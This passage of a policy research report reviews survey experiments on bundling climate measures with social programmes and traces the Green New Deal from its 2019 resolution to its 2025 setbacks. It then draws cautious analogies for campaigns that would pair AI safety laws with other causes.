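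The method measures preference, so it can't show crowding out. For one message to win, another has to lose, even if the participant finds both alarming. The test also never put two themes in the same message, so it doesn't show whether a sentence about extinction would weaken a leaflet about jobs. Even the winning theme may not lead to political action. In the study's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, often assuming it was up to them to retrain.

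## Experiments on policy packages that combine climate and social measures

Researchers have tested bundles of climate and social policy much more directly than the message tests on AI, by putting both kinds of measure into one proposal and asking people to judge it. Many of them use conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two packages whose features vary at random. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, showed Americans pairs like this one:

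| Feature | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Yes | Yes |
| Social programme | Affordable housing | None |
| Economic programme | None | Retraining for fossil-fuel workers |
| Rise in household energy costs | $35 a month | $10 a month |
| Government spending | $100 billion a year | $250 billion a year |
| Sponsors | Both parties | Democrats only |

Someone who picks A might want the housing, or might trust a bill with sponsors from both parties. One choice can't separate these reasons. But because the features vary independently, packages with affordable housing have, on average, the same costs, sponsors and other features as packages with no social programme. If people choose the housing packages more often, the housing must be the reason, apart from chance. Researchers call the difference the average marginal component effect:

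effect of housing = % of packages with housing that people chose − % of packages with no social programme that people chose

People had to choose one package from each pair, so the average package was chosen half the time. If each option appeared equally often, the published effects imply that people chose about 54% of packages with affordable housing and 43% of those with no social programme. These percentages don't measure how many people support a package, because someone who dislikes both packages in a pair still has to pick one.

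### Social programmes that made climate policy more popular

Bergquist and colleagues surveyed 2,476 Americans online in June and July 2019 and weighted the answers to match the population by race, age and gender. Each person judged three pairs in each of two experiments, so each experiment covered 14,856 packages. The first had 1,440 possible packages. To estimate all the effects at once, they used the model

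*Y* = *α* + *βC* + *γS* + *ηE* + *ζH* + *θG* + *λD* + *ωO* + *ε*

where *Y* is 1 if the person chose the package and 0 if not. The next six terms are for the carbon tax, social programme, economic programme, household costs, government spending and sponsors. *O* allows for the order of the pairs, and *ε* is the part left unexplained.

| Feature | Compared with | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
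| Job guarantee | No economic programme | +12 |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | No economic programme | +10 |
| Retraining for fossil-fuel workers | No economic programme | +6 |
| Affordable housing | No social programme | +11 |
| $15 minimum wage | No social programme | +9 |
| Free college tuition | No social programme | +8 |
| Government-run health insurance | No social programme | +7 |
| Carbon tax | No carbon tax | +4 to +6 |
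| Government spending of $250 billion a year | $100 billion | −4 |
| Government spending of $500 billion a year | $100 billion | −9 |
| Household energy costs up $35 a month | Up $10 | −12 |
| Household energy costs up $55 a month | Up $10 | −21 |

All seven social and economic programmes raised support. How the government would use the money from the carbon tax made no significant difference.

The costs are large enough to cancel most of these gains. Adding affordable housing (+11) would roughly offset an increase in energy bills of $35 a month instead of $10 (−12). At $55 a month, a package would need both housing and a job guarantee for the gains to slightly exceed the loss, assuming the effects are additive.

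The programmes' estimated effects also exclude the effect of their cost, because the experiment varied government spending separately. The 11-point gain for housing comes from comparing packages with the same average spending. If a real housing programme raised annual spending from $100 billion to $500 billion, the net gain would be only about 2 points. With the same increase in spending, free college would produce a net loss of about 1 point.

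Health insurance and free college raised support among Democrats but lowered it among Republicans. Republicans were indifferent to affordable housing and the minimum wage, and there was no strong evidence that any of the three economic programmes reduced their support. They preferred bills with sponsors from both parties.

Health insurance and free college also raised support more among Black and Hispanic respondents than among white respondents, and the minimum wage had its largest effect among Black respondents. The reported sample sizes imply that only about 250 respondents were Black, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The social programmes other than affordable housing had their strongest effects among people on low incomes.

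The second experiment varied the climate measures. Requiring clean electricity raised support by 10–11 points, whether or not nuclear power and carbon capture counted as clean. A plan to close coal plants by 2030 raised support among Democrats by 9 points and lowered it among Republicans by about as much. A climate bill can therefore divide the parties even without social programmes.

### Additions that made climate policy less popular

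Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) used a simpler design in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*. In August and September 2021, they surveyed 2,521 American adults, half of them liberal and half conservative. One group rated four climate policies alone: a carbon tax with the money returned to taxpayers, research funding, tax incentives for clean energy, and a requirement for 80% carbon-free electricity by 2030. The other four groups rated the same policies, each paired with one addition.

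Respondents could strongly oppose a proposal (scored 0), slightly oppose it (0.333), slightly support it (0.667) or strongly support it (1). The additions changed average support as follows:

| Addition | Examples | Effect on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Economic redistribution | Higher taxes on incomes above $400,000; monthly cash payments; public health insurance; unionised clean-energy jobs | 0.00 |
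| Infrastructure | Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 |
| Social justice | A commission on effects on marginalised groups; a quarter of infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or racial minorities | −0.05 |
| Pausing regulation | No new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | −0.08 |

Only the last two effects differed significantly from zero. One step on the scale is a third of a point, so the loss from pausing regulation is equivalent to about a quarter of respondents moving down one step, and the loss from social justice to about 15%.

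The pause was meant to attract conservatives, but it didn't raise their support, and people who called themselves somewhat conservative became less supportive. Liberals' support fell by more. Social justice measures reduced support among conservatives without clearly raising it among liberals.

In UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, the psychologist Leaf Van Boven, one of Marshall's co-authors, suggests that people object to policies they dislike more strongly than they favour policies they like. If so, swapping one side's favourite measure for the other's will tend to lose support overall. But Marshall and colleagues didn't ask what respondents thought of each addition separately, so they couldn't test this explanation directly.

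### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because the additions that lowered support in 2021 were not tested in 2019. They do disagree about economic programmes, which raised support by 6 to 12 points in 2019 and not at all in 2021, but only some of these programmes were the same in both experiments. Marshall and colleagues also averaged the results for four redistribution policies, so a popular one could have cancelled out an unpopular one.

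Matt Burgess, another of Marshall's co-authors, points out that the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative. That could explain why redistribution did better than social justice, but not why similar economic policies did better in 2019 than in 2021.

The form of the question probably explains part of that difference. Someone who strongly supports clean electricity might give it the top rating with or without a job guarantee, so their ratings would show no effect. If they had to choose between the two versions, they might pick the one with the guarantee every time. Forced choices therefore detect preferences among people who already support climate policy, while ratings show more directly whether an addition wins over anyone else.

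The 2019 packages also stated costs and sponsors, which Marshall and colleagues left out to keep attention on the policies' content. Without this information, people may have assumed that a cash payment or public health insurance would be expensive, or that Democrats had proposed it.

The samples differed too. Bergquist and colleagues' published figures imply a sample with about 1,040 Democrats and 660 Republicans. If an addition raised Democratic support by 15 points and lowered Republican support by 8, average support across the two groups would rise by about 6 points in such a sample, but by only 3.5 if the parties were equal in size. Party balance can't fully explain the different results for economic programmes, since Republicans in 2019 showed little sign of opposing them. When Marshall and colleagues reweighted their sample by party, their results barely changed.

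The surveys were also two years apart, a period that included the pandemic and a change of president. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (2019) found that Republican support for the Green New Deal fell as people became more familiar with it, and that this was associated with conservative media. Programmes linked to the Green New Deal might therefore have seemed more partisan by 2021. Researchers could test how much each of these differences matters by randomly assigning people in a single survey to choose between packages or rate them, with and without stated costs.

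### Average support and the partisan gap

Adding a social measure can make a climate policy both more popular on average and more divisive. In the 2019 experiment, adding government-run health insurance raised overall support by 7 points but widened the gap between the parties. Suppose the parties are equal in size and 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a climate bill. An addition that raises support by 15 points among Democrats and lowers it by 5 points among Republicans increases average support from 55% to 60%, but widens the gap from 50 points to 70.

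That is a good trade for a party that can pass the bill alone, but a bad one if the bill needs votes from both parties or the other party is likely to repeal it. Egler, Rhodes and Huddart note in *Affective Climate Polarization and Public Support for Just Transition Policy Bundles* (2025) that Canada repealed its consumer carbon tax in 2025, six years after introducing it nationwide, on the grounds that it was "too divisive".

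Marshall and colleagues measured the gap between liberals and conservatives, leaving out people who called themselves only somewhat liberal or somewhat conservative:

| Proposal | Liberal support | Conservative support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy alone | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| With social justice | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| With infrastructure | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
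| With a pause on regulation | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Only the narrowing of the gap under the pause was statistically significant, though the widening under social justice was close (P = 0.08). The pause was the least popular package, and it halved the gap almost entirely by making liberals less supportive. A campaign that aimed only to reduce polarisation would still have judged it the most successful.

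Marshall and colleagues suggest that lawmakers often bundle policies to win a particular colleague's vote, which can be worth more than a small loss of public support.

### Packages of climate measures alone

A bigger package is also harder to understand. Fesenfeld (2022), in *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, tested whether this matters in surveys of 9,115 people in Germany and the United States. Everyone first chose between proposals containing one measure each. About 3,000 randomly selected respondents then chose between packages containing four types of measure: subsidies for low-emission products, standards for producers, taxes on meat or fossil fuels, and restrictions such as meat-free days in public canteens or days when petrol cars couldn't enter city centres. Any of the four could be left at current policy. None was a social programme,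 so the experiment tested packaging in general, not the combination of climate policy with housing or wages.

A large tax increase by itself made Germans 15 points less likely to choose a proposal and Americans 27.2 points less likely. When the increase was part of a package, the drops were 8.9 and 18.2 points. Strong subsidies within a package added 14.1 points in Germany and 7.8 in the United States, while strict producer standards added 9.4 and 4.5. If these effects are additive, subsidies and standards together would more than offset the effect of a large tax increase in Germany, but only about two thirds of it in the United States.

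According to Fesenfeld's model, German respondents would choose a package with a high tax on fossil fuels only 30% of the time if it contained nothing to compensate for the tax. They would choose a package with the same tax 59% of the time if it also had strong support for cleaner transport, strict standards for carmakers and no driving restrictions.

Packaging reduced the effects of popular measures more than those of taxes and restrictions. Fesenfeld thinks that people simplify a complicated proposal by concentrating on its drawbacks. But some of the reduction could occur even if nobody is confused, because a tax decides the choice when it is the only difference between two proposals, whereas some people will reasonably accept a higher tax to get subsidies or standards they want.

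People also considered packages slightly more restrictive than single measures, by 0.13 points in Germany and 0.16 in the United States on a seven-point scale. Germans thought packages were slightly more effective too, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among Americans. In an American campaign, a longer list of measures may therefore seem more intrusive but no more effective.

### Compensation during Europe's energy crisis

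In December 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed European energy prices to record levels, 11,020 people in seven countries took part in another conjoint experiment. Natili and Pellegata (2026), in *What kind of energy transition?*, report the results from Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Poland and the United Kingdom. Each package combined an energy strategy, a form of compensation and a way to pay for both. The table shows how often people chose packages with each feature, where 50% is average:

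| Part of the package | Option | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Energy strategy | Invest in renewables | 54% |
| Energy strategy | Reduce production and consumption | 50% |
| Energy strategy | Keep relying on fossil fuels | 46% |
| Compensation | Support for affected workers | 53% |
| Compensation | Cash for low-income households | 52% |
| Compensation | Cash for all households | 51% |
| Compensation | Support for affected companies | 45% |
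| Funding | Wealth tax | 59% |
| Funding | Carbon tax | 50% |
| Funding | More public debt | 47% |
| Funding | Cuts to social spending | 43% |

The source of the money mattered more than who received it. The model predicts that people would choose a package of renewables and cash for poor households, funded by a wealth tax, 64% of the time, compared with 40% for renewables and help for companies, funded by cuts to social spending.

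However, every package included some form of compensation, so the experiment shows that people preferred helping workers to helping companies, but not whether they would prefer either to investing in renewables without compensation. Respondents also read in the introduction that climate policies were necessary and that governments had to protect jobs and incomes, which may have made packages that did both more attractive.

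Respondents who feared losing their jobs to environmental policy did not become more supportive when a package offered help to affected workers. That help appealed more to professionals and to people in jobs such as teaching and health care. Factory and other production workers became somewhat more favourable to renewables only when the package included cash for low-income households. Left-wing and centre-left respondents favoured renewables more when the package compensated workers or poor households, while right-wing respondents did not.

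### Whether compensation should match the costs

The 2019 American experiment contradicts the plausible idea that helping people who lose from a climate policy raises support more than an unrelated benefit would. Retraining fossil-fuel workers raised support the least of the seven programmes, even though it deals directly with a cost of climate policy. Affordable housing, which has little to do with emissions, raised support almost twice as much. Returning carbon tax revenue to the public did no better than other uses of the money.

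One explanation is the number of people who would benefit. Far more Americans worry about rent than work in fossil fuels. A job guarantee, the most popular addition, would cover everyone, including miners who lost their jobs. Bergquist and colleagues also found that keeping energy bills low mattered more than any programme. The largest rise in bills reduced support by 21 points, while a job guarantee increased it by 12.

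Fesenfeld's results fit the idea of matching compensation better, because subsidies for cleaner products make it easier to avoid the taxes, but his experiment didn't include unrelated benefits for comparison. In Europe, packages that compensated affected workers did only slightly better than those that gave cash to everyone, and helping affected companies was the least popular option, even though companies were also losing money. People evidently care about who gets help as well as whether the policy harmed the recipients. Marshall and colleagues found no average gain from a group of policies that included both unionised clean-energy jobs and general redistribution, so their results don't favour either kind of benefit.

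The Canadian experiment is a better test of whether matching compensation works where the costs are high. Egler and colleagues surveyed 3,400 people outside the big cities of British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba, the region that produces most of Canada's fossil fuels. Respondents judged two carbon taxes and two regulatory mandates, each alone and with five kinds of "just transition" support (help for workers and communities as the economy moves away from fossil fuels). The support made both carbon taxes more popular but had mixed effects on the mandates.

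Adding social measures worked best on people with weak or mixed feelings about the two sides of the climate debate. Those with strong feelings mostly didn't change their views, and some reacted against the additions. Politicians had already attacked the idea of a just transition. In 2023 Alberta's premier called it a plan to eliminate "hundreds of thousands of good Alberta jobs", and the federal bill that Parliament passed in 2024 was called the Sustainable Jobs Act. An offer of help doesn't reassure people who see it as confirmation that the government plans to close their industry.

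Matching compensation therefore seems useful for a policy with an obvious price, such as a carbon tax, but it isn't reliably better than a popular benefit for everyone. Added measures work best when many people want them for their own sake and few strongly object.

*Climate change mitigation and workers' interests* (2025) reports a British survey that found high support across parties for a programme that included renewable energy, public ownership and guaranteed jobs. Support rose further after people read arguments written with the help of ten opponents of the policy, whom the researchers had asked to persuade people like themselves. The published account describes reactions to the whole programme but doesn't compare them with reactions to its climate measures alone, so the survey can't help decide between the two kinds.

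### Applying the results to AI

None of these experiments tested an AI policy, so they provide only an analogy. The lesson that probably transfers best is that obvious costs and strongly disliked additions can outweigh popular additions. The exact effects are much less likely to carry over. A job guarantee that adds 12 points of support to a climate package might add more or less to a law requiring AI safety tests.

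All of these experiments also started from climate policy, whereas a bundle built around AI risk would add it. In Marshall and colleagues' survey, conservatives gave climate policies alone an average score of 0.44, slightly toward opposition, while liberals gave them 0.71. If an AI safety bill began with equal support from both sides, adding a carbon tax might reduce conservative support, much as adding social justice measures did for climate policy. Adding better power lines might reduce it less, since infrastructure had little effect on either side.

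There would also be less reason to compensate households for an AI safety law than for a carbon tax. A carbon tax raises household energy bills, but the cost of safety tests would fall first on AI companies. Retraining people who lose their jobs to AI would address a harm that the technology causes with or without the law. Retraining might still be popular, and messages about job losses did best among the AI messages that Americans compared, but its popularity wouldn't show that people had accepted the safety rules.

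People may also have weaker feelings about AI policy than about climate policy. If so, the Canadian results suggest that adding other measures could change their minds more easily. Any gains in support might not last once politicians and the media took sides, as when Republican support for the Green New Deal fell.

Researchers could test bundling directly by randomly assigning Americans to rate an AI safety law alone, with a climate measure, with help for displaced workers, or with both. Each version should state its cost, and the sample should include equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. If about half the public supported the AI safety law alone, the study would need roughly 1,600 people per group, or about 6,300 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Detecting the same difference within each party would take twice as many. The researchers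 could then show participants arguments from both sides and ask again a few weeks later, to see whether any gain in support lasted after they had heard the opposing arguments.

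## The Green New Deal as a test of bundling climate and inequality

The Green New Deal shows what happened when politicians took a bundle of climate and social policy to Congress. It left out AI risk, so it is only an analogy for campaigns that include AI. But unlike any survey experiment, the case covers seven years of real politics, including the passage and partial repeal of a major law.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Green New Deal resolution in February 2019. The House version, *H. Res. 109* (2019), called for a ten-year national mobilisation to reach net-zero emissions, get all of the country's electricity from clean sources, upgrade every building and expand high-speed rail. It also promised everyone a job with a family-sustaining wage, paid leave, a secure retirement, health care and affordable housing, and called for stronger unions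 and protection from monopolies. It covered such varied subjects that the House referred it to 11 committees.

The resolution contained no taxes, budget or penalties, and passing it would not have changed any law. Supporters could therefore endorse everything in it without deciding what to give up if they couldn't have it all.

The preamble justified the combination by describing "several related crises", including falling life expectancy, four decades of stagnant wages and the greatest income inequality since the 1920s. It argued that climate change hits poor people and racial minorities hardest, and that the original New Deal of the 1930s had excluded many of them. These are reasons to share the benefits of climate policy fairly, but they don't show that a country needs a job guarantee to cut its emissions.

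Supporters also had a political argument. In McElwee, NoiseCat and colleagues' *Memo*, the progressive polling group Data for Progress praised the plan for moving beyond "exclusively market-based approaches" to warming. The group predicted that fighting inequality and climate change together would mobilise progressives and persuade swing voters. A market-based bill that Markey co-wrote had already failed in Congress.

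### The narrower bill of 2009

That bill would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on it.

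The political scientist Theda Skocpol examined the failure of cap-and-trade legislation in *Naming the Problem* (2013). The main group behind the legislation was the United States Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of businesses and environmental organisations. Skocpol said the alliance had concentrated on making deals in Congress instead of energising supporters, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). The alliance expected its business members to win over Republicans, whose votes it needed because Democrats from fossil-fuel states reliably opposed limits on carbon.

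In WGBH's *Will the Grass Be Greener in Obama's Second Term* (2013), Skocpol said that by 2006 the Republican Party already had a plan to discourage its politicians from compromising on cap and trade. Reformers still expected a bipartisan deal in 2009, partly because conservative economists had come up with cap and trade.

Skocpol contrasted this with the campaign for health reform, which Congress narrowly passed in 2010. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the campaign group Health Care for America Now worked from what she called the "left edge of the possible", while the climate alliance chose a moderate, business-friendly position that attracted no grassroots movement.

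Supporters of bundling can use this to argue that a climate campaign needs a broad public base. But the health campaign had many organisations behind one cause, so its success is better evidence for mass organising than for combining causes.

The environmentalist Bill McKibben made a different objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. Half a health reform still helps patients, he argued, but the world had delayed climate action so long that a small carbon price would no longer do enough. That is a reason to want a more ambitious climate policy, but it is a reason to add housing or health care only if those additions win the votes that the policy needs.

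Senate rules also made the narrow bill harder to pass than the Democrats' 2022 climate law. Cap and trade needed the usual 60 votes, but a procedure called budget reconciliation allows tax and spending measures to pass with a simple majority. In April 2009 the Senate voted 67 to 31 against using reconciliation for cap and trade. Democrats used it for the 2022 law, which therefore needed ten fewer votes.

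### Support before and after the publicity

Before most people had heard of it, the Green New Deal was popular with both parties. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities described it to registered voters in late 2018, and 81% supported it, including 64% of Republicans. They asked again in spring 2019, after the resolution had become national news. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* reports a sharp fall among Republicans and steady support among Democrats. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* gives the figures by group:

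| Republican voters | Support, late 2018 | Support, spring 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 75% | 64% |
| Conservative | 57% | 32% |
| Watched Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
| Watched Fox News less often or never | 71% | 56% |

In spring 2019, 96% of liberal Democrats and 88% of moderate Democrats supported the plan, so the parties had moved far apart in four months.

The 2018 description covered clean electricity, better infrastructure, energy efficiency, research and job training, but didn't mention a job guarantee, health care or housing. The original 81% therefore measures support for a much narrower package than the resolution. Some Republicans may have changed their minds because they learned what else the plan contained, and others because they learned who had proposed it. The pollsters had warned in MPR News' *Survey* (2018) that most Republicans might not yet know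 that the plan came from the political left.

Opponents of the Green New Deal publicised it heavily. Nexus Media News reports that in the days after Ocasio-Cortez launched the plan, Fox News aired more than three times as many prime-time segments about it as MSNBC and CNN combined. According to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*, more than half of Fox's segments in mid-February didn't mention climate change, and some of the coverage was false, including claims about banning hamburgers.

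Frequent Fox viewers made up 35% of Republican voters, according to Gizmodo's *Thanks to Fox News, Republicans Now Hate the Green New Deal*. Combining the two groups in the table gives a fall in overall Republican support from about 65% to 44%, or 21 points. If support among frequent viewers had fallen by only 15 points, as it did among other Republicans, the overall fall would also have been 15 points. By this rough estimate, the extra fall among frequent viewers accounts for about 6 of the 21 points.

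That estimate could be too low, because people who don't watch Fox can hear its claims from friends and politicians. It could also be too high, because frequent viewers may follow politics more closely and would have heard about the plan anyway. Support also fell among Republicans who rarely watched the channel, so Fox's audience can't account for the whole change.

Republican politicians also wanted more attention for the resolution than its sponsors did. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019) lists 102 Democratic sponsors in the House and no Republicans, but a Republican, Jody Hice of Georgia, tried to force a vote there with the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 132* (2019). Senate Republicans did get a vote in March 2019. All of them opposed the resolution, and most Democrats voted "present" instead of taking a side.

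By 2020, 40% of Republicans said they had heard a lot about the Green New Deal, compared with 23% of Democrats (Data for Progress, 2020). People who had heard more were also more likely to describe what they had heard as mostly negative. Opponents had evidently reached their audience better than supporters had reached theirs.

McConnell (2022), in *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*, tested how the name alone affects support for the policy. She surveyed 1,203 people in rural parts of 11 western states in early 2021. Some rated an unnamed policy that would "reduce greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs, and invest in infrastructure". Others read the same description with the words "the Green New Deal" added. The name lowered average support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Support fell by 0.93 points among Republicans and by less among Democrats, whose drop could have been due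 to chance. A third version added warnings about local drought, wildfire and heat, which didn't clearly restore support.

The name "Green New Deal" had become a liability independent of the policy's contents, but most of the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans was there even when the name wasn't mentioned. Without the name, Democrats gave the policy an average of 6.2 and Republicans 3.2, a gap of 3 points. With it, the gap was 3.6 points. These results cover only the people who answered, fewer than 1 in 100 of those McConnell's team tried to reach.

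Advocates say that support has lasted. Adcox and Fraser of Data for Progress reported in *Poll* in 2024 that 65% of voters backed a Green New Deal after reading a description, including 85% of Democrats, 64% of independents and 45% of Republicans. These figures can't be compared directly with the Yale ones because the wording differed. The plan also beat an opposing argument by 59% to 31%, but that argument covered only wasted taxes and the national debt. Opponents in a real campaign would also talk about energy bills and socialism.

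### What survived bargaining

By the time Democrats won the presidency and narrow control of Congress in the 2020 elections, a formal coalition, the Green New Deal Network, backed the Green New Deal. Common Dreams' *Green New Deal Network* lists 15 member organisations, including Greenpeace, the Sierra Club, the Service Employees International Union and the Movement for Black Lives. In its *POLL* (2021), the coalition promoted a bill to invest $10 trillion over ten years.

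President Biden's Build Back Better plan began at $3.5 trillion, and the House passed a version costing about $2 trillion in November 2021. No Republican senator was willing to vote for it, so any one of the Senate's 50 Democrats could stop it. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, did so that December, citing inflation and the bill's cost. He later agreed to a much smaller bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, which became law in August 2022. No Republican voted for it, and the vice president broke a tie in the Senate.

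It is the largest climate law the United States has passed, with roughly $370 billion for energy and climate over ten years by the estimates made at the time. That is less than 4% of what the coalition had asked for. The social measures shrank even more:

| Subject | 2019 resolution | Build Back Better (House version, 2021) | Inflation Reduction Act (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | All electricity from clean sources | Tax credits and grants | Tax credits and grants |
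| Work | A guaranteed job; stronger unions | Bigger tax credits for projects paying prevailing wages | The same |
| Health | High-quality care for everyone | Cheaper insurance and lower drug prices | Both, on a smaller scale |
| Families | Paid family and medical leave | Paid leave, free preschool and subsidised child care | None of these |
| Housing | Affordable homes for everyone | About $150 billion for housing | Mainly energy upgrades |

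The climate side had losses too. Manchin had already blocked a programme that would have paid electricity companies for adding clean power and charged those that didn't. The final law required the government to offer oil and gas drilling leases before it could offer new wind and solar leases.

Still, climate policy survived much better than support for families and housing. Several of the remaining social measures were cheap or saved the government money. Letting Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, negotiate drug prices reduced its spending, and a minimum tax on large corporations raised revenue. The wage rules were conditions on the climate tax credits. A large solar project could get a credit worth 30% of its cost if it paid prevailing wages and trained apprentices, and 6% otherwise. Unions therefore had a reason to defend the credits, and environmentalists had no separate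 social programme to trade away.

Data for Progress' *The Green New Deal is Incredibly Popular* reports that during the negotiations more than half of House Democrats backed at least one Green New Deal bill, but only 11 had signed on to every core bill. With so few members committed to the full bundle, leaders could drop parts of it without losing many votes. This fits the argument that a broad coalition helps to put subjects on the agenda but doesn't protect them all once bargaining starts.

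Senate procedure also gave senators a reason to combine causes. Reconciliation gives the majority only a few chances to pass a budget bill, so senators try to put many priorities into each bill. Drug-pricing measures and solar credits might have passed separately under different rules.

### The repeal of 2025

Republicans regained the presidency and the Senate in the 2024 elections and kept the House. In July 2025 Donald Trump signed a law that ended tax credits for electric cars after September and for home solar panels and efficiency work after December. New wind and solar farms could still claim credits if they began construction by 4 July 2026 or entered service by the end of 2027. The law also took back unspent climate grants. Separately, as the Kresge Foundation notes in its 2025 annual report, the federal government froze, delayed and terminated billions of dollars in climate and energy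 funding.

Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act had hoped that local benefits would protect it. Most of the factory investment announced after 2022 was going to Republican-held districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their colleagues to preserve the energy credits. But only two Republicans voted against the final bill in the House, so at least 19 of the 21 voted for it.

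The repeal was itself bundled into a bill that extended the tax cuts from Trump's first term, which would otherwise have expired, and funded border enforcement. A Republican who wanted to keep the clean-energy credits but cared more about the tax cuts therefore had reason to vote for the bill. Members never voted on the credits separately, and such a vote might have gone differently.

Local interests won some concessions. An earlier House version would have given wind and solar developers only 60 days to start construction, and a Senate draft added a tax on some wind and solar projects. Republican senators from states with clean-energy industries, including Iowa, which gets most of its electricity from wind, helped extend the deadline and remove the tax. Credits for nuclear power, carbon capture and batteries lasted longer than those for wind and solar. The projects' locations may explain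 this, though many Republicans already preferred nuclear power and carbon capture.

Medicare kept the power to negotiate drug prices that it gained in the 2022 law, but the law's extra insurance subsidies lapsed at the end of 2025. Attaching health care to climate policy didn't fully protect either. Congress could keep the drug savings and cut the wind credits because nothing in law required it to treat them together.

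A law passed without the other party's votes can still be hard to repeal. The 2010 health reform also passed without Republican support, yet a Republican Senate failed by one vote to repeal much of it in 2017, when millions of people had insurance through it. By contrast, many of the factories that the 2022 law encouraged were still under construction in 2025, and few voters stood to lose anything as personal as their health cover from its repeal.

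### The end of the network

The Green New Deal Network closed on 31 December 2025, explaining that conditions had "fundamentally changed" and that a structure built for one moment was "no longer the right vehicle for what comes next" (quoted in Yoder, 2026, *Climate activists take on a new foe*). Yoder writes that the coalition had never meant to be permanent, but that Trump's re-election hastened its end. Voters were paying more attention to the cost of living, and the government was hostile. Some of the network's staff and supporters moved on to opposing data centres.

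The sponsors introduced the Green New Deal resolution in 2019, 2021 and 2023 but, as of March 2026, had not introduced it in the new Congress. Weigel (2026), in *The Green New Deal fades as climate activism evolves*, gives three reasons for its decline. Environmental groups became more involved in racial justice after 2016, many young activists turned to the war in Gaza after October 2023, and Democrats began to centre their campaigns on affordability. The Sierra Club lost members and donors during its turn towards antiracism. Alex Soros, a major donor, complained that the Sunrise Movement, the youth group that had promoted the Green New Deal, now talked only about Palestine.

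This looks like dilution, but the causes Weigel describes went well beyond the jobs and housing in the resolution. A group can combine climate with wages and still decline to take a position on a foreign war. Sunrise saw its changes as necessary to its original aim, arguing in its *2025 Impact Report* that nobody could win a Green New Deal under an authoritarian government. Members who accept that argument will see resistance to Trump as climate work, but a donor who paid for climate campaigns may not.

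Corbin Trent, who handled Ocasio-Cortez's press requests in 2019, told Weigel that campaigners should now drop the "tarnished" brand and put affordability first, with climate as a secondary aim. This would keep much of the bundle but reverse its priorities. Ocasio-Cortez said she was still preparing a Green New Deal for public housing, a narrower bill that combines two of the original subjects.

### Coalition builder or partisan label

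On the favourable reading, the bundle created the coalition that passed the 2022 law. Sunrise and its allies pressed the 2020 Democratic candidates to offer large climate plans, and Biden's team invited Sunrise leaders to help write his plan. Adcox and Fraser, in *Five Years After Its Introduction*, credit the resolution with shaping the law, and the Green New Deal Network claimed to have helped secure its climate provisions. Both had an interest in claiming this influence. But Democrats passed a climate law with 50 senators after failing with close to 60 in 2010, and something had made the party more united on climate.

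It is harder to argue that the social guarantees won the votes in Congress. Manchin's vote was the last one Democrats needed, and he agreed only after the party had dropped most of the guarantees. The movement may have made climate important enough to the party that it kept the climate measures when it dropped child care and housing. But a large youth campaign about only clean energy and jobs might have done the same.

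The unfavourable reading is that the Green New Deal tied climate to one party and so made the law easy to repeal. The fall in Republican support and McConnell's experiment are both evidence for this reading. So is the fact that in 2025 Congress left alone most of the infrastructure law that 19 Republican senators had supported in 2021. But that law mainly paid for roads, bridges and other public works, and the Trump administration still held up its money for electric car chargers.

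Climate change was also a partisan issue long before 2019. Rode and Ditto (2021) cite research that had already found party and ideology to be among the strongest predictors of whether people played down climate change. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* partly blames how prominent liberals took up the cause, while Skocpol emphasises the Republicans' shift to the right. Nearly all House Republicans voted against cap and trade, even though it had conservative origins, business backing and no job guarantee.

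A recent survey suggests that removing the social programmes wouldn't win back many conservatives. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher et al., 2025) found that 96% of liberal Democrats but only 26% of conservative Republicans supported moving the economy to 100% clean energy by 2050, even though the question didn't mention housing, health care or the Green New Deal. Yet 77% of conservative Republicans supported paying farmers to store more carbon in their soil, so some climate measures can still win support from both parties if they are modest and help people conservatives want to help.

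The evidence that the Green New Deal helped make climate a higher priority for Democrats is therefore stronger than the evidence that its social guarantees won votes for the law. There is good evidence that the label put Republicans off, but little that a narrower bill would have won enough Republican votes to pass. Both readings can be partly right, since a campaign may unite one party in ways that repel the other.

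Researchers can't separate these effects using one country's history, because the bundle changed at the same time as the president, the Senate procedure, the economy and the Republican Party. Comparing American states would work better. McConnell notes that New York and California have proposed or adopted parts of the bundled approach. Researchers could match such states with others that passed climate laws without bundling them, then track which laws survived when another party took control. They would still have to adjust for the fact that the states most willing to pass a bundle are usually those where Democrats are least likely to lose power.

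## How international AI summits widened their agenda

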